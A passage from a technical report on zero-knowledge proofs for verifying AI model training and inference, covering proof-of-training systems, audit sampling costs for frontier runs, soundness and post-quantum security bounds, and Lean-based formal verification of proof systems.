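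The proof may also allow too much error. The circuit built by Akgül and colleagues accepts each updated weight if it lies within a tolerance that combines rounding errors with the error of their softmax approximation. The softmax part alone is 0.003 by default. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, which for LoRA is often 0.0001 to 0.0002. If the tolerance applies directly to the weights, as their formula indicates, a dishonest trainer could replace an update with one more than ten times as large. Proofs failed when they altered the learning rate, but the circuit checks the learning rate against a published value, so this test doesn't show that the circuit would catch altered updates.

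### Proving a property of the training

Some results are easy to check without repeating the steps that led to them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that Otti, a compiler for optimization problems, proves that a solution is optimal in less than 100 milliseconds by showing that the gradient there has the right properties. For a problem with a single lowest point, for example, a gradient of zero shows that the search has found it. Language model training has no such test because it usually stops before the gradient reaches zero and can end at many different points.

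An auditor can instead measure how well the finished model performs. *zkLLMPoT* describes a protocol for this:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, such as the loss on held-out text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences.
4. The trainer proves the value of the objective for the committed weights on those sequences.

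A trainer who knew the sequences before committing could train on them and get a misleadingly good result.

If the model predicts 511 tokens with a total loss of 1,022, its average loss is 2 per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. An auditor can also compare the losses for two groups of people to test for unfairness, or look for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests that the model has memorized it.

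The amount of proving work doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the proof needs no backward pass, so existing inference provers could produce it with a small addition for the loss. For sequences of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. These times come from benchmarks of separate operations, not from one complete proof. At the rate for the 13-billion-parameter model, a test on a million tokens would take about three days.

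A test result shows what a model can do, but not how a company trained it. The company could use forbidden data, exceed a limit on computing power or start from stolen weights, and the model could still pass the test.

VeriDP proves a narrower claim, that the training was differentially private. The trainer limits each example's influence by shortening its gradient and then adding random noise. If the maximum length is 5, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4) before the noise is added. A customer cannot tell from the finished model whether the trainer did either, so VeriDP proves both operations at each training step.

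The system uses the GKR protocol and handles models of up to 11.2 million parameters, taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. At the slower rate, one pass over 50,000 examples would take about five days. In tests by Xia and colleagues, its proofs were under 4 kB and took less than a millisecond to check. On two tiny models, with 17 and 513 parameters, proving took 92 and 143 times as long as running the training step without a proof.

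| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training iteration | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| VFT | Many LoRA steps, merged into one proof | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 s per step |
| VeriDP | Shortened gradients and added noise | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34–8.5 s per example |
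| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on test sequences | 13 billion parameters | 131 s for 512 tokens |

### The cost of proving a frontier run

Proofs of training could also help governments regulate AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and regulators rely on companies to report their own totals. A proof could confirm a reported total without revealing the model. Proofs could also help countries that don't trust each other enforce an agreement on AI development.

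In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged this impractical in *Verifying international agreements on AI*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite their estimate of the overhead, which is about 5 × 10^5. At that rate, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost

$100 million × 500,000 = $50 trillion,

which is more than the US economy produces in a year.

An auditor can reduce the cost by checking only some of the steps. VeriML, an early system, already proved just a few training iterations, which served as a challenge to the trainer. If 1% of the steps in a run are false, a random check misses them with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss them is

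0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

so the auditor catches at least one false step with about 95% probability. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run.

Sampling steps is not enough on its own, because proving each step also has to become much cheaper. In a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000. At an overhead of 5 × 10^5, proving one step would cost $500 million and proving 300 would cost $150 billion.

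### Commit during training, prove afterwards

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to do both for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure. The description itself stays secret.
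2. The company proves one complete step on examples that the auditor picks from the dataset, to show that the description matches what its GPUs do.
3. During training, the GPUs build Merkle trees over six blocks of intermediate values per layer and publish the roots. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, this makes 756 roots per step.
4. A device on the network hashes the data that the machines exchange.
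5. Once the company can no longer change the hashes, the auditor picks steps at random, and positions within them.
6. The company reruns those steps from stored weights and proves in a zkVM that the selected values match the hashes and follow from the correct arithmetic.

Without the network device, all the evidence would come from the company, which could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor can install its own tap on the cables or rely on network cards that sign their measurements, though the cards offer less protection against tampering.

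The zkVM uses eight precompiles to check values supplied by the GPUs, and does not run the training program itself. The most important precompile takes about 90 constraints to prove one multiplication of two BF16 numbers and the addition of the product to a 32-bit (FP32) running total, including the rounding. The proof therefore covers the floating-point model that the company trained, not an integer version of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the zkVM RISC Zero as their reference design, so the framework would carry over from blockchains, but the floating-point circuits would be new.

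Thaler's protocol and Freivalds' check don't work when every addition is rounded. Proving one entry in the product of a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix and a batch of activations means proving 16,384 multiply-adds, which takes about 1.5 million constraints. With 2,048 tokens, the product has 33.6 million entries, far too many to prove, so the auditor picks 4,605 of them at random. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all the errors is about 10^-20.

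Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, with the following mix of checks:

| Check | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or 0.33% of the cost of the run. Checking 300 full steps would cost $4.2 million. Checking all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, even if only a sample of the entries in each matrix were checked. This estimate is far below that of Baker and colleagues mainly because it covers proving much less of the computation.

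These prices assume that a GPU proves a million constraints per second, a rate nobody has yet measured for the new precompiles. They also assume 2,048 tokens per step. Real steps for models of this size process millions of tokens in many smaller batches, so the auditor would have to sample the batches too.

The larger overhead is the slowdown in training itself, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at 2% to 10%. Most of it comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, because the company must be able to reproduce every bit when it reruns a step. On eight H100 GPUs training a 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed order slowed the run by 1.6% with 2,048-token sequences and by 8.2% with 8,192-token sequences. The researchers estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%.

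The total could be higher in practice because the tests used only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Another common method, tensor parallelism, splits individual matrices. The deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tried for it reduced communication speed within a machine by 64% to 89%, though they expect a custom program to avoid most of this loss. Xia and colleagues also mention a working system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later reruns random parts on trusted hardware instead of proving them. It slowed training by 11% to 36%.

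### What sampling gives up

A full proof would catch a single false step, but a small sample would almost certainly miss it. If one of 100,000 steps is false, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and an auditor would need 95,000 checks to reach 95%. This matters if a company needs only a few steps to do something it wants to hide, such as training on a small set of forbidden documents. Sampling within matrices leaves a similar gap. The guarantee covers only errors in at least 1% of entries, which is 336,000 wrong entries in a product with 33.6 million.

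Limits on total computing power are easier to enforce, because breaking them takes many training steps. If a company trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use undeclared examples, and an auditor who checks seven steps at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

Hardware errors make failed checks harder to interpret. Chips occasionally compute a wrong result without reporting a fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. When the company reruns an affected step, it gets different values from those it hashed, so it can't produce a valid proof. If there were 1,000 errors, they could affect 1% of 100,000 steps. The same 300 checks would then have a 95% chance of including at least one affected step, even if the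 company were honest. If the auditor excuses isolated failures, a dishonest company can pass off its own changes as hardware errors.

The company also has to keep enough data to rerun any step the auditor might choose. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB. The plan includes 81 TB of storage, enough for the latest 100 steps, but keeping the weights from all 100,000 would take 81 PB. To allow checks on older steps, the company could save occasional checkpoints and replay the training from the nearest earlier one, though the replay uses more GPU time.

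### What remains unbuilt

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Several of the 13 open problems they list concern types of training that the first version leaves out, including mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres. The network devices also can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

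Progress on proving training depends on making the backward pass of attention deterministic with less than 5% overhead. The deterministic version is currently 23% to 82% slower than the ordinary one. Developers also need a fixed way to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model, because the layout of those bytes depends on the communication software's settings.

The third is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target of one million parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and know of no one who has reached it. They call this the riskiest part of the plan and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

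## What a valid proof guarantees

A valid proof shows that a set of constraints holds for a committed model. A customer can conclude that the model they paid for produced an answer only if five things are right: the mathematical protocol, the cryptographic assumptions behind it, the constraints that describe the model, the code, and the published commitment. Blockchain companies have tested parts of all five with money at stake. Neural networks add new constraints, as well as commitments to weights that customers often can't see.

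### What blockchains have tested

| Layer | What has to hold | Tested on blockchains | New with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | False statements almost never pass | Sumcheck, LogUp, Merkle-tree commitments | LogUp in chunks, joint openings for tensors of different sizes |
| Assumptions | Nobody can break the hash function or the elliptic curve | Widely used hashes and curves | Very little |
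| Constraints | Only the correct output satisfies them | Range checks, hashing, processor instructions | Softmax, rounding, expert routing, limits that keep sums below the prime |
| Code | The verifier carries out every check in the protocol | Shared libraries for field arithmetic and hashing | Verifiers for language models |
| Commitment | It fixes the data the customer has in mind | Account balances that anyone can recompute | Weights that may be secret |

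A flaw in a rollup's proof system could let a thief withdraw other people's coins. Blockchain companies therefore publish their code, pay outside firms to audit it and offer bounties for bugs. *If It Compiles, It Is Correct*, by LambdaClass, an engineering company that works on proof systems, warns that one bug in a zkVM can put billions of dollars at risk. It describes arithmetic and off-by-one errors that thousands of test cases failed to catch, and adds that auditors miss bugs too.

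This history is good evidence for parts that neural-network provers reuse unchanged, such as hash functions, but weaker evidence for rewritten code. Sable, for example, uses the KoalaBear prime from blockchain provers but does the arithmetic with its own GPU programs.

The new constraints have already contained mistakes. During Sable's development, a randomized search found values that satisfied the constraints for one rounding step but didn't match the integer model's definition. Solberg added the missing limit and a test that the verifier rejects such values. Researchers have also published attacks on some proof systems, and ways to make a valid proof guarantee less than it seems to.

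Flaws in a proof system may be harder to notice in AI than on a blockchain, where a forged rollup proof soon causes someone to lose money. A forged inference proof only changes the text a customer receives, and the customer may never find out.

### How Sable gets to 103 bits

Cryptographers measure soundness in bits. A proof has k bits of security if each attempt to cheat succeeds with probability at most 2^-k. For Sable, Solberg calculates 103.4 bits.

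A dishonest company computes the Fiat–Shamir challenges itself, so it can make many attempts in private. If it gets a challenge it doesn't want, it can change its message slightly and hash again. With Q hash evaluations, its chance of success is at most about Q · 2^-103.4. A trillion hashes per second for a year is about 2^65 evaluations, which gives a chance of at most about 1 in 400 billion.

The company can attack whichever step is weakest, so the lowest total determines the security of the whole proof:

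| Step | Bits from the mathematics | Bits from proof of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking random positions in the codeword | 73.4 | 30 | 103.4 |
| Lookups | 92.9 | 11 | 103.9 |
| One round of sumcheck or GKR | 119.7 | – | 119.7 |
| Combining and folding codewords | 163.6 | – | 163.6 |

The errors don't add up over the hundreds of thousands of challenges in a proof, because each hash evaluation is an attempt at only one challenge.

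The 73.4 bits come from Sable's 153 random checks of the encoded data. Under the theorem that Solberg uses, a dishonest prover can't open a commitment to a false value unless its codeword has errors in about 28% of positions. One random check misses those errors with probability 0.717, and 153 checks all miss them with probability

0.717^153 ≈ 2^-73.4.

Sable's proof of work supplies the other 30 bits.

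Security figures are comparable only if they count attempts in the same way. Song states an error of at most 2^-40 for FlashProve-Next, which allows for 2^64 hash evaluations over the whole life of the service. Sable's stated error is 2^-103, but with that many evaluations its bound is 2^-39.4, almost the same as Song's. However, Song's figure is the chance of missing a response in which about half the work is wrong, while Sable's applies even if only one value is wrong.

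### Proven and conjectured bounds

The number of random checks depends on which mathematical result the developers rely on. For codewords twice as long as the data, as in Sable, the options are:

| Basis | Bits per check | Checks needed for 73.4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Proven, using the simplest theorem | 0.415 | 177 |
| Proven, using the theorem behind Sable | 0.480 | 153 |
| Conjectured | About 1 | 74 |

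Many STARK developers used the conjecture because it halves the number of checks, which account for much of the proof's size. If Sable made only 74 checks, they would provide 35.5 bits of proven security.

In late 2025, researchers disproved the strongest versions of the conjecture. This removed the justification for some advertised security levels, though it did not immediately give anyone a way to forge proofs. In the December 2025 article on Ethereum's proving targets, Kadianakis warned that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80. The Ethereum Foundation set zkVM developers a target of 100 proven bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of that year.

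Sable would meet the first target but not the second. Reaching 128 bits would take about 205 checks instead of 153, and Solberg would also have to strengthen the lookup step, for example with a larger extension field.

Even Sable's proven figure has one gap. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers this exact combination of codeword lengths and folding steps, so the analysis combines existing theorems round by round. The gap probably matters little in practice, because the step it affects has 163.6 bits and could lose 60 before it became the weakest step.

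The calculation also treats the hash function BLAKE3 as a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are independent random numbers. No real hash function is one, but cryptographers routinely make this assumption, and blockchain proofs depend on it too. Sable generates challenges using BLAKE3 in a non-standard mode, which is faster but adds a small risk.

### Quantum computers

Curve-based commitments instead assume that it is impractical to recover a secret number from the result of multiplying a known curve point by it. No practical way to do this on an ordinary computer is known, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. For KZG, it could recover the secret number τ from the published ceremony points, and anyone who knows τ can open a commitment to a false value. zkLLM, VeriLoRA and DeepProve all use curves, so such a computer would break their soundness.

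Proofs that someone had already checked would still be convincing, because nobody could have forged them at the time. But if a court first saw a curve-based proof after such a computer existed, it would need separate evidence, such as a trusted timestamp, that the proof was made before then.

FlashProve and Sable use no cryptography other than hashes. Xia and colleagues call hash-based systems "plausibly post-quantum", and Razzaq reports that Anthropic says FlashProve offers post-quantum security. A quantum computer would still reduce the number of bits of security, because Grover's algorithm can find a lucky outcome in roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts. A 103-bit proof might therefore withstand only about 2^52 quantum hash evaluations. Each one would be much slower than an ordinary hash, but Solberg's bound doesn't cover this kind of attack.

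### Machine-checked security proofs

A protocol's security argument can run to dozens of pages, and a reviewer can easily miss a mistake. Anthropic and its collaborators therefore proved FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

They also wrote a second verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is too slow for everyday use, so customers would normally run the C++ verifier. According to Pogorelec, the two gave the same result on every test proof. Tests can't rule out a specially made proof that only one of them would accept, but in an important dispute an auditor could run the Lean verifier instead of relying on the C++ code.

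Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the repository includes an interactive tool for this.

No part of the prover has been formally verified. A correct verifier rejects false statements whatever program produced the proof, so bugs in the prover don't threaten soundness, but they could threaten secrecy. If a bug made the prover reuse random numbers that should be fresh, for instance, its proofs could reveal the weights. The company serving the model bears this risk, not its customers.

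### Checking the statement as well as the proof

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* shows why people still have to read the statements being proved. It describes how Succinct used Anthropic's Claude to write Lean proofs for VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs with about 3% more proving work. VEIL's security depends on about 30 pages of arguments that had not been peer reviewed.

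Lean exposed an error in the paper. Succinct had claimed that one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning it leaks nothing, but it is only statistically zero-knowledge, meaning the leak is too small to matter. The correction makes no practical difference, since the Fiat–Shamir step would weaken a perfect guarantee anyway.

The definitions and theorem statements were harder to get right than the proofs. Claude sometimes defined dishonest provers that knew less than a real attacker would, and a soundness theorem about a weakened attacker doesn't rule out attacks by a stronger one. Claude also confused the order of "for every" and "there exists". Saying that every lock has a key doesn't mean that one key opens every lock, and a similar swap changes the meaning of a zero-knowledge theorem. Lean can't detect such mistakes because it checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as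 stated, not whether the theorem is the intended one.

The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for formal verification by hand. Most of the human effort went into reviewing the definitions, and people may have to read about a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol. Dalal recommends writing those lines by hand and using the model only for the proofs, and says the exercise does not replace peer review.

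Others who work with formal proofs draw similar conclusions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has made proofs easier to write, so the main difficulty is now specifying what to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run certain tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code. It also mentions a bug in Lean's proof checker, although a badly written definition is a much more likely source of error.

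Song's FlashProve-Next paper makes this kind of review easier by labelling whether each technical claim has been checked in Lean or rests on a written proof, an assumption, a measurement or an estimate. It also marks open questions. The Lean part has 696 definitions and theorems with no missing proof steps.

### From zkVMs to neural networks

Verification has gone further for zkVMs, at least at the level of constraints. SP1, a zkVM, has a separate set of constraints for each kind of processor instruction. A project listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, extracts the constraints from SP1's code and proves in Lean that any values satisfying them give the result required by the official RISC-V model. The proof therefore covers the constraints in the software people run, not only those described in a paper.

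A project backed by the Ethereum Foundation is doing the same for some shared building blocks. It has covered KoalaBear arithmetic and the folding step of FRI in Plonky3, a widely used proving library, and Merkle tree checks in RISC Zero. A neural-network prover that used this code would benefit directly, but Sable doesn't use it, so its developers would need to verify their own code.

Neural networks also lack an equivalent of the official RISC-V model. Solberg wrote both the definition of Sable's integer model and the constraints that enforce it, and proved on paper that the constraints allow exactly one output and never wrap around the prime. But no independent standard specifies how softmax should round, so a reviewer has to judge the definition as well as the proof.

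Errors can also enter when developers turn a protocol into code. The public zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested didn't tie the weight values to the claim, although it rejected shortened inputs, corrupted activations and incomplete weight files. zkLLM's protocol includes a commitment to the weights, so checking the paper in Lean would not have found the problem. An auditor has to try changing everything the proof is supposed to hold fixed, including the weights.

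### Which weights the commitment fixes

Even a perfect verifier only checks a proof against a published fingerprint, so customers need the right one. Sable's verifier needs two fingerprints, one for the weights and another for everything else that defines the model, such as lookup tables and scales. Solberg insists that neither may come from the server that answers the request. A company that could supply the second fingerprint for each request could choose its own tables and prove a different function.

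A public registry solves this and also ensures that every customer sees the same fingerprints. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute the fingerprints. If they are closed, customers would also need the one-time proof that every weight is in range. That proof would take about 33 billion lookups, less than 5% of the number in one 16,384-token proof, but Solberg hasn't built it.

A fingerprint also doesn't show which model the company tested. The company could publish safety results for one set of weights and commit to another. An outside evaluator can check for this by asking for proofs of the model's test answers and verifying them against the fingerprint that customers use. The evaluator also needs to know which system prompt customers get, since the same weights can behave very differently under another prompt.

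### Computation outside the proof

A commercial service usually runs more than one model pass. It may search the web, call tools, filter the reply or have a second model summarize the first one's reasoning. Sable can treat a search result as part of the prompt, but the proof doesn't show where the result came from or whether it is accurate. FlashProve-Next leaves text from other models out of its first version, although a company could commit to those models separately.

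A proof also doesn't show what else a company's computers were doing. Song describes the guarantee as possession of a valid record of the computation, not evidence of which GPU ran it. This limit may matter more to a regulator than to a customer. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, but a regulator would also need to know whether a data centre was training a new model at the same time.

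Suppose a data centre has 1,000 GPUs that can each process 10,000 tokens per second, or 864 billion tokens a day in total. If the company can account for 600 billion, about 30% of the capacity is unexplained. Even a complete account would not show whether the work ran in that data centre, so the regulator would also need measurements from the site.

A missing proof is also hard to interpret. Song's target is for an honest service to fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million. An honest service handling a billion responses a day could therefore have up to about 950 failures a day.

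### Capability and correctness

Customers often take a model's size as a sign of its quality. Xia and colleagues warn against making this assumption when relying on a proof, because a model can have the advertised architecture and number of parameters and still be much less capable than its size suggests. A proof of correct inference would still be valid for such a model.

Customers need evidence of how well the committed model performs, such as a zkLLMPoT proof of its score on an auditor's test text. But a good average score doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is true. If the model invents a court case in an answer, the company can still produce a valid proof that the committed model generated that answer.
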